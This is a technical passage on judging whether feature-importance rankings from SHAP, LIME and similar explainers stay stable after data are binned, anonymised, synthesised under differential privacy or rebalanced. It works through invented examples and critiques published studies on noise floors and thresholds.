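*Advantages of Synthetic Noise and Machine Learning for Analyzing Radioecological Data Sets* recommends both repeating runs with different random seeds and shuffling the outcomes to judge individual importance scores. Both methods work equally well for judging agreement between rankings.

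Suppose the bank now uses ten features and runs five analyses on each version of its data. All the numbers here are invented.

| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Mean Spearman | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with original | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.96 |
| Banded with banded | 10 | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Original with banded | 25 | 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| Original with shuffled outcomes | 25 | 0.10 | −0.52 to 0.61 |

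The last mean is a little above zero because tree models favour columns with many distinct values, such as income. The observed agreement, as a share of the distance between the two references, is

$$\frac{A_{\text{observed}} - A_{\text{no signal}}}{A_{\text{repeats}} - A_{\text{no signal}}} = \frac{0.78 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.85$$

Banding therefore removed about 15 percent of the available agreement. If the original runs had agreed with each other at only 0.80, the same 0.78 would give a ratio of 0.97, and the bank would have little reason to think that banding had changed the ranking.

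The second row of the table also helps readers avoid mistaking noisier rankings after the transformation for a shift towards different features. If banded runs agreed with each other much less than original runs do, the cross-comparison would fall even if the average ranking had stayed the same.

### Why a significant correlation is not enough

A small p-value for a Spearman correlation shows only that the two rankings are related, although many analysts treat it as evidence that the transformation preserved the ranking. The test's null hypothesis is that the rankings are unrelated, and rejecting it is unsurprising when both models are trained to predict the same outcome from versions of the same data.

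The bar is also low. According to *Critical values for Spearman's rank correlation coefficient*, a correlation above 0.648 is significant at the 5 percent level with ten features, and with 30 features 0.364 is enough. Suppose the most important of ten features falls to eighth place and the seven features that were below it each move up one. The squared differences add up to 49 + 7 = 56, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 56}{10 \times 99} = 0.66$$

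This is significant even though the model's main feature has nearly dropped out of the ranking. All 25 comparisons between original and banded data in the invented bank results would also pass.

*Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (1986) warned that correlation is misleading for deciding whether a new measurement method can replace an old one, and connected the analysis of agreement to each method's repeatability. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) makes the related point that, for rankings of classifiers, the useful test is whether one correlation is higher than another.

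For feature importance, the analyst compares the correlation between repeated runs on the same version with the correlation between runs on different versions. A t-test on the pairs would be wrong because each run appears in several pairs, but the analyst can shuffle the version labels instead. In the bank's example, the average correlation is 0.89 within versions and 0.78 across versions, a gap of 0.11. If banding made no difference, the labels "original" and "banded" would be arbitrary, and any other division of the ten runs into two groups of five would be as likely to produce a gap that large. If three of the 126 possible divisions, including the real one, give a gap of at least 0.11, the p-value is 3/126, or 0.024. With three runs per version there are only ten divisions, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.10.

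A large p-value in this test does not show that the rankings were preserved either, since a test on a few noisy runs could miss a real change. To claim preservation, the analyst has to set the largest acceptable drop in agreement beforehand, say 0.05, and then show with some confidence that the actual drop is smaller. One way is to resample whole runs many times, leave out any pair that matches a run with itself, and check that at least 95 percent of the recalculated drops are below 0.05. Five runs are too few for this, and 20 would be safer.

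Sometimes only two features matter, such as age and income. Caraker and colleagues take the difference between their scores in each of $M$ models and calculate

$$Z = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference and $s$ is its standard deviation. They call the order unstable if the size of $Z$ is below 1.96. Suppose age leads income by 3, −1, 4, 1 and −2 in five original runs (again, invented numbers). The average is 1, the standard deviation is 2.55 and $Z$ is 0.88, so the order was never settled, and a swap after banding would mean very little. With so few runs, a t-test would require about 2.78 instead of 1.96. $Z$ also grows with the number of models, so with enough of them it can pass the threshold even if the two features still swap places in 40 percent of runs. The share of runs in each order is worth reporting next to it.

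### A fixed forest with binned ages

Patel applied a noise floor to a fixed-model comparison. The model was a random forest trained on UCI Adult, a 1994 extract from the US census, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. After training, Patel froze the forest and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin. The six conditions used three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. In each condition, Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 held-out cases. To measure the noise floor, Patel ran both explainers on the unbinned ages with several seeds and compared the runs.

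The median Spearman correlation between repeats was 0.997 for SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. The next table gives the results for binning. The first two columns of figures show the median change in age's score as a multiple of the median change between repeats. In the last column, a change counts as large if it exceeds 95 percent of the changes between SHAP repeats.

| Bins | SHAP change / floor | LIME change / floor | Spearman, SHAP | Spearman, LIME | Large SHAP change, same predicted class |
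|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.23 | 0.979 | 0.986 | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 45% |

The rankings barely changed. With 12 features, a Spearman correlation of 0.993 corresponds to one swap between neighbours, and 0.979 to three. The median overlap of the top three features was 100 percent in every condition. Yet SHAP's value for age changed by more than its noise floor every time, and for 45 to 94 percent of people it changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. Someone using the explanation to judge how much age mattered would have seen these changes, but someone using it only as a shortlist of features would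 not.

Checking the predictions would not have revealed this. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of cases. The forest's AUC, which measures how well it ranks high earners above the rest, was 0.914 before binning and never fell below 0.910 afterward.

The multiples measure how detectable a change is, not how much it matters. The largest, 59.4, corresponds to a median change of 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability, and the smallest to less than a tenth of a point. Giving KernelSHAP more samples would lower the floor and raise every multiple without making any change more important, so the raw sizes belong in the report too.

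Binning changed LIME's rankings by more than LIME's floor in only two of the six conditions, both with three bins. Finer binning may still affect LIME. Patel used the same seed for the binned and unbinned explanations of a case, so both used the same random copies and much of the sampling noise cancelled out. The repeats that set the floor used different seeds, so their noise did not cancel. LIME's rankings could therefore agree better after binning than between two runs on identical data. However, someone comparing two LIME runs with different seeds could not tell the effect of five or ten bins from sampling noise.

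SHAP's larger response to binning doesn't count against it, because binning changes the input that a fixed model effectively receives. SHAP values must sum to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, so any change in that gap must change at least one feature's value, whereas LIME's linear model can absorb it in the constant. Patel offers this as one possible reason why the explainers differ. Other possible reasons are that LIME fits a straight line across the steps created by binning, and that its greater noise hides a real effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

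The multiples come from one dataset, one binned feature and one forest, so they may not hold in other settings. Because the forest never changed, the floor includes only the explainer's noise and not the variation that retraining adds. Using it to judge a comparison that involves retraining would make nearly any transformation look harmful.

### How far retraining moves a ranking

The noise floor for retraining varies too much between models for a single threshold to work for all of them. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports a mean Spearman correlation between training seeds of 0.990 for a random forest and 0.909 for a neural network, on data from elite leagues. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, ranked features by how a transformer's attention spreads information among them, and found correlations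 of only about 0.65 to 0.80 between three seeds. A correlation of 0.85 between rankings from original and transformed data would therefore be a clear drop for the random forest, but higher than retraining alone produced for the transformer.

The floor also depends on the measure. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used 47 features to predict whether shipments of medical supplies travelled by air or by surface. They compared SHAP rankings from 20 runs of each model, each with a new split. Over all the features, logistic regression was the most stable, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.917, while a random forest and a gradient boosting model had correlations of 0.76 to 0.79. But the two tree models had the most stable top-five lists, with an average Jaccard similarity (the number of features in both lists divided by the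 number in either) of 0.76 and 0.80, compared with 0.38 for the basic neural network. The tree models' low correlations came mostly from features with scores near zero, which changed places at random.

Instability near the top of a ranking often comes from correlated features. In the breast cancer data, a tumour's worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98, and Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost models ranked them in different orders in 48 percent of comparisons, close to the 50 percent expected from random ordering. Correlation alone doesn't make the order unstable. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but changed order only 2 percent of the time, because one is clearly more important than the other. In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026), systolic and diastolic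 blood pressure were the top two predictors in one member of an ensemble and at the bottom of the ranking in some others.

Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are collinear, no ranking can match each model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order. If two features carry nearly the same information, some good models rely more on the first and others more on the second. A ranking of the two must therefore change with the model, be wrong for some models or declare a tie.

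Individual explanations can be even less stable. The team simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. If a bank found that banding changed the main reason for 40 percent of its applicants, it would need to measure how often individual applicants' main reasons change between models without banding before attributing the changes to banding.

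Averaging the scores over many models makes the ranking steadier. In simulated data, averages of 25 models put correlated features in a different order less than 1 percent of the time. But the order of perimeter and area differed between averages of 25 models 30 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for single models. The reported figure for averages of 50 is zero, but the team trained only 50 models for this test, so there seems to have been only one such average. An analyst who compares averages across two versions of a dataset also needs to calculate the floor from averages. Two averages of 25 runs each require at least 50 runs on the original data.

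In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested how altering data changes feature rankings, using the variation from retraining alone as a baseline. They trained neural networks to recognise influenza infection from the proteins and metabolites in 60 samples of lung cells, then added up to several thousand columns of random noise to the metabolite data. Ten times for each setting, they trained two networks on the original data with different random seeds and one on the enlarged data. They calculated the baseline by comparing the rankings from the two original-data networks using weighted Kendall's tau.

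Rankings varied considerably between runs even when nothing had changed, with some molecules near the top in one run falling below the median rank in another. Agreement with the original ranking dropped further as more noise columns were added. In the smaller of two network designs, enlarging the metabolite part of the network and shrinking the protein part kept the rankings much closer to the original. But the resized networks became less accurate as the noise increased, while those left at their original size stayed almost perfectly accurate.

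## Synthetic and anonymised data

Owners of confidential records who release an altered copy want outsiders to reach the same conclusions from it as they would from the original. Comparing importance scores for this purpose mainly tests the fidelity of the data, and the explainer is only a measuring tool. The comparison nearly always involves retraining the model on the altered copy.

The check requires the original records, so usually only their owner can run it. The score also reveals a little about those records, so a privacy guarantee for the copy does not cover the score. Generating several copies and releasing the one that agrees best with the original also reveals a little that the guarantee does not cover.

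### Two standards of privacy

A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifiers, the values an outsider could use to recognise someone, with at least k − 1 other records. *VeriX-Anon* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) cites Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87 percent of the US population. Data owners usually achieve k-anonymity by replacing exact values with ranges.

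Suppose the bank makes its data on the four applicants 2-anonymous. A and B both get an age of 25–35 and an income of 26–38, while C and D get 45–55 and 62–74. An analyst who needs numbers replaces each range with its midpoint, so the ages become 30 and 50 and the incomes 32 and 68. Both columns now carry the same information, which is the pair an applicant belongs to. A linear model that uses only age and one that uses only income therefore make the same predictions, 192 for the first pair and 268 for the second. In each model, the feature used gets a global SHAP score of 38 and the other gets zero. The analyst could determine which feature ranks first from the original data, but not from the anonymised data.

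Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a release, not of the released data. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A procedure $K$ is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$\Pr[K(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[K(D') \in S]$$

Some versions add a small constant δ to the right-hand side. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most 11 percent. With ε = 10, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which guarantees very little privacy. Procedures meet the definition by adding random noise, so a smaller ε means more privacy and more distortion. Once fitted, a differentially private generator can produce any number of synthetic datasets without further loss of privacy.

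### An early proposal for medical records

Mendelevitch and Lesh proposed the check in 2021 as one of several tests for synthetic medical records. They were writing about a generator from the company Syntegra, which treats each patient's history as a sentence and trains a language model on these sentences. Their procedure trains the same kind of predictive model on the real and synthetic records, computes SHAP values for both and compares the two rankings by nDCG. They expected an nDCG close to 1.0, but not identical rankings, because small changes in training can reorder features.

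They argue that a real dataset is itself a sample. A study of 1,000 heart patients has to represent some 19 million Americans with the disease, so the synthetic and real records should look like two samples from one population. If so, a better target than that number would be the agreement between two separate samples of real patients. The data's owner can estimate this by splitting the real records in half, although these smaller samples will agree somewhat less well than full-sized ones. A fixed target near 1.0 doesn't account for this baseline and, as the five-feature example showed, even a random order can score fairly high on nDCG.

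Mendelevitch and Lesh also describe an error that comparing feature importance between real and synthetic data cannot detect. If hospital records omit whether a patient has a "do not resuscitate" order, any model trained on them to predict death will perform badly. A good generator reproduces the omission, so models trained on the real and synthetic data could rank the remaining features identically even though both lack the most important one.

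### Differentially private synthetic data

Giles and colleagues tested the idea in the most detail, using two differentially private generators. PrivBayes builds a network in which each column depends on a few others, at most three in these experiments. It estimates how likely each value is given those other columns, and draws new records from the estimates. It adds noise both when choosing the network and when estimating the probabilities. PATE-CTGAN trains a neural network to produce records that other networks, the teachers, cannot tell from real ones. Each teacher gets a separate batch of 1,000 records, and noise is added to what the generator learns from the teachers.

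The team trained random forests on the original and synthetic data and compared the forests' SHAP scores by cosine similarity, RBO and the correlation-corrected RBO. They did this 25 times for each value of ε. They also computed two baselines. One resamples each column separately, which keeps its distribution but destroys all relationships between columns. The other permutes the features at random.

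The scores need to be compared with the baselines because chance agreement depends on the number of features. With RBO at $p = 0.9$, rescaled to a maximum of 1, a random ordering of three features scores 0.64 on average, compared with 0.56 for five features and 0.41 for fifteen.

The five artificial datasets had 10,000 rows each and a yes-or-no outcome. The team used only PrivBayes on them.

| Dataset | Features | Importance in the original data | Agreement with PrivBayes data |
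|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 categorical | two high, three low | high for ε above 0.4, falling towards the baselines below that |
| 2 | 5 categorical, all carrying the same information | nearly equal | RBO reduced, mainly at small ε; the other two measures held up better |
| 3 | 15 categorical | one high, the rest in two clusters | much lower, overlapping the baselines |
| 4 | 15 continuous | many similar values | slightly lower than for dataset 3 |
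| 5 | 3 categorical | clearly separated | close to 1 at every ε |

The synthetic data preserved broad groupings of features better than their exact order. In dataset 1, the average scores separated the two strong features from the three weak ones at every ε, but showed the right order within each group only at ε = 10. Those averages came from 25 synthetic datasets. A researcher who receives only one cannot average out the variation between datasets, which grew as ε fell.

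The low RBO for dataset 2 is little evidence about the synthetic data. When every feature carries the same information, the ranking depends on chance in training, so retraining on the original data changes it too. Cosine similarity and the corrected RBO were higher because neither penalises such reshuffling much. Column resampling also does well on this dataset because it makes all features look equally unimportant, and these equal scores resemble the original ones.

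Extra features make each probability table noisier because all the tables share one privacy budget. If a column has five categories and depends on three others with five each, its table has 625 cells, and 10,000 rows leave an average of 16 per cell. A standard way to protect a count is to add noise with an average size of 1/ε, where ε is the table's share of the budget. If a total ε of 0.4 is split evenly across six columns (five features and the outcome), the noise averages 15 per cell, about as much as the counts themselves. With sixteen columns it averages 40. These figures are rough, since PrivBayes also uses part of its budget to choose the network, but each added column leaves less for the others.

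The experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of the gaps between their scores. Dataset 5 was the easiest on both counts, with the fewest features and the widest gaps, while datasets 3 and 4 had many features with closely spaced scores.

The result for dataset 5 also looks too good at the smallest ε, 0.0001. At that setting, replacing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{0.0001}$, so replacing all 10,000 can change it by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. If PrivBayes recovered the ranking almost every time, it would also have to produce that ranking at least 37 percent of the time from data in which the three features had swapped roles, where it would be wrong. (The figure is 14 percent if the definition counts a replacement as two changes.) No generator with this guarantee can therefore recover rankings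 reliably. Either the scores depended partly on this particular dataset, or the software protects records less than its setting implies. Giles and colleagues cite Stadler and others, who successfully attacked two differentially private generators at supposedly strict settings.

### Results on real records

The three real datasets were harder. They included features the team had engineered from the original columns, such as household summaries or the product of two measurements.

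| Dataset | People | Outcome | Average correlation between features | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 32,561 | income above $50,000 | 0.149 | PrivBayes generally above the baselines for ε over 0.1 |
| Household (Costa Rica) | 9,557 | one of four poverty levels | 0.219 | comparable to the baselines |
| Polish survey | 4,895 | intention to work abroad | 0.325 | above the baselines only at high ε |

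Adult was the most favourable case. Its leading features, including relationship, marital status, age and capital gain, had fairly distinct scores. It also had the most rows and mostly categorical columns, which suit PrivBayes.

In the Household data, several of the strongest predictors summarised a whole family, such as the schooling of its members. PrivBayes generates one person at a time and does not model who lives with whom, so in effect every synthetic household has one member. The family summaries lost most of their importance at every ε. Relaxing the privacy setting helped only slightly, because reducing the noise cannot restore a relationship that the generator never represented. The bank would have the same problem with a feature such as the number of earlier applications from the same address. An owner can predict this failure without training anything by listing the features that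 depend on more than one row.

The features in the Polish survey had nearly equal importance scores, partly because they were strongly correlated. Even with the original data, age and the product of age and body mass index swapped places in the ranking depending on the random seed. The corrected RBO was higher than plain RBO for all three datasets, with the largest increase for the Polish survey. Some increase was inevitable, because the correction can only add to the score.

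For PATE-CTGAN, agreement between feature importance on the original and synthetic data showed no consistent trend as ε rose. Its scores overlapped with the baselines on the Household and Polish data and were better on Adult. It did better than PrivBayes at low ε and worse at medium and high ε. Since reducing the noise didn't consistently improve agreement, noise is probably not what limits it, and a better generator may help more than a weaker privacy guarantee.

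Column resampling removes all relationships between columns. At low ε, its feature rankings still agreed with the original's better than either generator's did, especially on the Household and Polish data.

The most useful benchmark compared the original data with random subsamples of it. At high ε, both generators had RBO scores similar to those of a subsample containing 1 to 10 percent of the records, or roughly 330 to 3,300 people in the Adult dataset. At low ε, the synthetic data did worse than a 1 percent subsample. Data owners can report this kind of figure to people who don't know what RBO is. A 100 percent subsample is the original dataset, so any disagreement there comes from retraining and provides a noise floor.

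The study's conclusion reports poor agreement when privacy is "moderate or high", which it defines as ε above 0.1. This inequality appears to be reversed, because smaller values of ε mean more privacy. The detailed results describe agreement as low for all three datasets when ε is below 0.4, although the discussion of the Adult dataset puts the turning point nearer 0.1.

Giles and colleagues recommend testing a generator on the original data before anyone relies on its output. They acknowledge that this may defeat the purpose of a synthetic copy, which is to let people start work before they have access to the original. The problem is smaller if the data owner, who already has access, runs the test.

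### Good predictions from a different model

The synthetic data often supported better predictions than expected from the importance scores. In the same experiments, forests trained on synthetic records almost always predicted real outcomes better than forests trained on resampled columns. The exceptions occurred at very low ε, particularly in the Polish data. Many forests trained on synthetic records still performed close to chance, but at high ε they approached the accuracy of the original model. Giles and colleagues suggest that a model can learn something usable from imperfect data even though noise can still change how it ranks its features.

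Yavo, Khoury and colleagues (2026) run both kinds of test in *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data*. They generate data with CTGAN, which PATE-CTGAN adapts, and TVAE, which learns to compress records into a short code and rebuild them. Neither generator has a formal privacy guarantee. A filter then replaces synthetic records that are closer to a real person than that person's nearest real neighbour is, until the share of such records falls below a chosen threshold.

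For the importance test, they train XGBoost on real records and again on synthetic ones, compute permutation importance for each model, and compare the rankings by rank-biased overlap (RBO). Unlike in the usual design, they shuffle the columns of the same real test set for both models, so any mismatch comes from the models or from chance in the shuffling. If a model learned little from the synthetic data, however, shuffling can't lower its accuracy much, so its importance scores will be small and their order mostly noise.

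Like the formula of Giles and colleagues, their RBO stops at a fixed depth, in this case the number of features. Without rescaling, identical rankings at $p = 0.9$ would score 0.69 on Cardio (heart disease, 11 features), 0.77 on Adult (14 features) and 0.91 on Credit (credit card defaults, 23 features). A reader who compared raw scores would conclude that Credit had the best synthetic data, even if the rankings matched exactly on all three datasets.

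The predictive results are good. The table shows the AUC on real test records for XGBoost models trained on each source, before filtering.

| Dataset | Real records | CTGAN | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.755 |
| Adult | 0.928 | 0.894 | 0.898 |
| Cardio | 0.801 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

Training on synthetic records lowered the AUC by 0.024 to 0.034, and no filter setting changed it by more than 0.011. These losses are much smaller than those Giles and colleagues reported at strict privacy settings, as expected without privacy noise. The generators also had an advantage because Yavo and colleagues had tuned each one over 50 trials to bring the accuracy of the model trained on synthetic data close to that of the model trained on real data.

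Synthetic datasets that gave similar accuracy differed in how well they preserved correlations between columns. The team ranked the pairs of numerical columns by the strength of their correlation and compared the real and synthetic rankings. On Adult, the Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.81 for CTGAN and 0.44 for TVAE, although TVAE's AUC was slightly higher. Feature importance depends partly on how features correlate, so two synthetic copies that differ this much could well produce different importance rankings, and the AUC would not show this difference.

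On Cardio, several simpler classifiers, including logistic regression, did better when trained on synthetic records than on real ones. Some linear models gained 5 to 8 percent in AUC. Yavo and colleagues found that the generators had smoothed the data. Variation in how tightly records cluster fell to about a fifth of its original level, with fewer dense clumps and fewer isolated cases. This probably made the general pattern easier to learn, but unusual patients were under-represented. A model trained on synthetic data can therefore outperform one trained on real data and still be the wrong model for studying which features matter in rare cases.

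### Using SHAP to check an anonymisation

Daga and Ramu use importance scores for a different purpose, to check whether a cloud provider anonymised a dataset by the agreed method. The data owner pays the provider to make the data k-anonymous while preserving its value for prediction. The agreed method builds a decision tree that groups people with similar outcomes, then replaces each person's values with the range found in their group. A cheaper method splits the records on randomly chosen features and ignores the outcome. Both methods return a table of ranges, and the owner cannot tell which was used by looking at it.

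Their attribution test works as follows:

1. Train an XGBoost model on 2,000 original rows, compute SHAP values and pick the three features with the highest average absolute values.
2. Replace each range in the anonymised data with its midpoint, train the same kind of model on 2,000 of those rows and compute SHAP values for the same three features.
3. For each feature, measure the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of SHAP values, and raise an alarm if any distance exceeds a threshold.

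The experiments used 8,000 rows from each of seven datasets, with k = 5. The table gives the largest of the three distances. Its third column comes from a provider that drops 5 percent of the rows but otherwise follows the agreed method.

| Dataset | Correct anonymisation | Correct, but 5% of rows dropped | Random splitting | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.512 | 0.220 |
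| Bank Marketing | 0.418 | 0.621 | 1.262 | 0.460 |
| Diabetes | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.242 | 0.135 |
| Electricity | 0.420 | 0.498 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
| Nomao | 1.163 | 0.752 | 1.005 | 1.279 |
| Credit Default | 0.248 | 0.218 | 0.381 | 0.273 |
| MagicTelescope | 0.194 | 0.200 | 0.767 | 0.213 |

Daga and Ramu first tried a single threshold of 0.45, tuned on Adult. It wrongly flagged correct processing on Nomao and missed random splitting on Diabetes and Credit Default. With a separate threshold for each dataset, the test detected random splitting on six of the seven datasets and raised no false alarms.

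Random splitting moved the SHAP values further on those six datasets, and nearly four times as far on MagicTelescope. This supports the idea that anonymising data without regard to the outcome damages the relationships a model relies on, but it does not show that a shift in SHAP values is a reliable warning of that damage.

### Why Nomao failed

The Nomao dataset has 118 features and is used to predict whether two records describe the same place. Correct anonymisation moved the SHAP values by up to 1.163 and the random-splitting shortcut by up to 1.005, so any threshold high enough to accept correct anonymisation would also accept the shortcut. Daga and Ramu attribute this to the number of features, which they say makes correct processing change the SHAP values more than random splitting does.

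They don't explain how this happens, but the agreed method suggests a possible mechanism. It uses the outcome to form groups, then gives everyone in a group the same midpoint in every column. In a column with many distinct values, the midpoint can nearly identify the group, and the group predicts the outcome. A feature that originally predicted the outcome poorly can then substitute for one that predicted it well, as happened with age and income when the bank made its four applicants 2-anonymous. With 118 columns, there are many possible substitutes, and the original top three features may lose much of their importance to them. Groups formed at random predict the outcome less well, so identifying them is less useful. The test would not show which features gained importance, because it follows only the original top three.

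The difference could also be due to chance. When the provider followed the agreed method but dropped 5 percent of the rows, the largest distance on Nomao fell from 1.163 to 0.752, well below the figure for random splitting, and the distance for one feature fell from 1.163 to 0.452. If dropping so few rows can change the distance this much, a gap of 0.158 between two single runs doesn't show that correct processing generally moves the SHAP values further.

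### How reliable is the alarm?

Daga and Ramu's test raised no false alarms because of how they set the thresholds. Apart from rounding, each threshold is 1.1 times the distance for correct anonymisation in the same table, so the correct runs had to pass. They describe calibrating on a small local sample, which would be sound if they then tested on a different sample. Measuring the false alarm rate requires correct runs that were not used to set the thresholds.

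The runs with dropped rows give some idea of how new correct runs might score. They exceeded the threshold on Adult, Bank Marketing, Diabetes and Electricity, and Daga and Ramu count these as successful detections. But if the provider drops rows at random, the remaining 95 percent are an ordinary sample of the same data, anonymised by the right method. A test that flags such samples on four of seven datasets would probably flag many honest providers. On Electricity, dropping the rows moved the SHAP values further than random splitting did, and random splitting exceeded the threshold by only 0.005.

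The Adult dataset provides a more direct comparison, because a second experiment repeated the correct anonymisation with 5,000 rows and the same k. The distance for the feature "relationship" was 0.088 in the first experiment and 0.444 in the second, so the second would have failed the threshold of 0.220 from the first. The three leading features also changed, from age, relationship and years of education to age, marital status and relationship. Daga and Ramu attribute this to the composition of the sample and not to instability, but the distinction makes no practical difference to someone who has to set a threshold.

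The second experiment also varied k from 2 to 30. In correct runs, the average distance the SHAP values moved showed no steady trend as k rose, although larger groups hide more detail and would be expected to move the values further. The distance was 0.17 at k = 2, 0.43 at k = 12 and 0.20 at k = 20. At k = 4 and k = 12, random splitting moved the SHAP values less than the correct method did.

Daga and Ramu also tested random splitting with only one seed, as they acknowledge. Each figure in that column describes a single random tree, and another seed might have split on more useful features by luck. They argue that their explainer gives a stable fingerprint because it computes SHAP values exactly, without sampling. That removes the explainer's noise, but the 2,000 training rows are still a sample, and the test does not measure how much the results would vary after retraining on a different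 sample. To measure this, an owner could correctly anonymise perhaps 20 separate samples and set the threshold from the spread of their distances, then test that threshold on further correct samples and on many random trees.

Predictive accuracy distinguished the two methods more clearly. Daga and Ramu trained classifiers on both versions of the data and compared their F1 scores, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed cases and false positives. Over seven datasets and 11 values of k, correct anonymisation scored higher in 71 of 77 comparisons. The other six were ties on Diabetes, where both methods scored zero. On Nomao, the average F1 was 0.883 with correct anonymisation and 0.743 with random splitting, a large loss that the SHAP distances did not reflect. Daga and Ramu suggest replacing the SHAP comparison with a test based on held-out F1. That test would also need a threshold,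 because an owner sees only one version of the anonymised data and must judge whether its F1 is too low.

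## Rebalanced, imputed and bias-adjusted training data

Analysts also alter data to help their own models train. They add examples of a rare outcome, fill in missing values, or adjust training so that a model makes similar errors for different groups of people. The columns keep their names, so the feature importance rankings from before and after the change look easy to compare. Whether the rankings should match depends on why the analyst made the change.

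### Rebalancing

Most loans are repaid, so a model that rarely predicts default can usually be right and still be of little use to a lender. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, adds artificial examples of the rare class, each at a random point on the line between a real example and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class.

Simpler methods copy rare rows at random or discard common ones, and their effect can be worked out exactly. Let $\pi$ be the share of applicants who default. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of default for an applicant with features $x$ are

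$$\log\frac{P(1\mid x)}{P(0\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid 1)}{p(x\mid 0)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Balancing the classes by copying or discarding rows at random shifts every prediction by the same constant on the log-odds scale. If 10 percent of a bank's loan applicants default, balancing multiplies every applicant's odds of default by nine. A model that learns the balanced data perfectly will then put a typical applicant's risk at 50 percent instead of 10. SHAP values computed on the log-odds scale measure distance from the average prediction, so the constant cancels. If the original model also learns its data perfectly and both models use the same background rows, their SHAP values are identical for every applicant. Any measure of agreement between the two sets of values will be at its maximum, even though the bank would refuse people on the basis of risks several times too high.

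In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) looked for this kind of harm in five real datasets, using two kinds of tree ensemble. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the people it gives a 20 percent risk have the outcome. Liu measured calibration error by sorting predictions into ten bins and averaging the gaps between predicted and actual rates, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

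Liu also compared SHAP rankings on one dataset, credit-g, which describes 1,000 loan applicants in 48 columns. Thirty percent of the applicants are in the rarer class. The rankings from gradient boosting models trained with and without SMOTE had a Spearman correlation of 0.96, and the leading features kept their order. The table gives the calibration error on credit-g, averaged over the two kinds of model.

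| Training data | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.093 |
| SMOTE | 0.100 |
| Random undersampling | 0.181 |
| SMOTE, then recalibrated on held-out data | 0.026 or 0.043, depending on the method |

SMOTE therefore did slight damage here that the ranking did not reveal. Undersampling did far more damage, but Liu did not compare rankings for it. The usual accuracy measures would not have revealed the damage from SMOTE either. Averaged over all five datasets, SMOTE slightly improved AUC and F1 but worsened calibration. The correlation of 0.96 is also reported without a baseline for how much the ranking varies by chance, so it is unclear whether SMOTE changed the ranking at all.

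Liu concludes that SMOTE corrupts the probability scale but leaves what the model has learned largely intact, though another result in the same paper complicates this. If SMOTE changed only the share of each class, a simple formula could undo the shift. On the gradient boosting models, however, the average calibration error was no better after applying the formula (0.096) than before (0.090). Liu explains that SMOTE also changes how features are distributed within the rare class, and a model could well learn something different from that.

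The small calibration error on credit-g also suggests that SMOTE barely affected the predictions for real applicants. Changing only the class shares would raise a predicted risk of 30 percent to 50 percent. SMOTE may have had little effect because Liu converted categories to one-hot columns before resampling. SMOTE can then create applicants with values such as 0.4 in a homeowner column, and a tree can separate these rows from the real ones.

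### Studies that found larger changes

In *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems*, Stando, Cavus and Biecek (2023) applied six balancing methods to 21 real datasets, trained logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost models, and explained every model on the same unmodified test rows. They mention two earlier studies, each limited to one or two datasets. The first found that SMOTE preserved the correlations between features, and the second found that one variant of SMOTE changed feature importance on both of its blockchain datasets.

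Stando and colleagues used a Wilcoxon test to compare permutation importance before and after balancing. They also compared partial dependence profiles, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Near Miss, which keeps the common-class rows closest to the rare class, changed both the most and made some models much worse at predicting. Random undersampling gave the largest gains in balanced accuracy, but it also changed the models' behaviour.

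The two kinds of comparison sometimes disagreed. With random oversampling, XGBoost's profiles changed least, but random forests passed the importance test more often. The test's design may partly explain this. It probably paired the features, in which case it tested for a general rise or fall in importance and could miss a change in their order. If two features exchange scores, one rises by as much as the other falls, and the changes cancel out.

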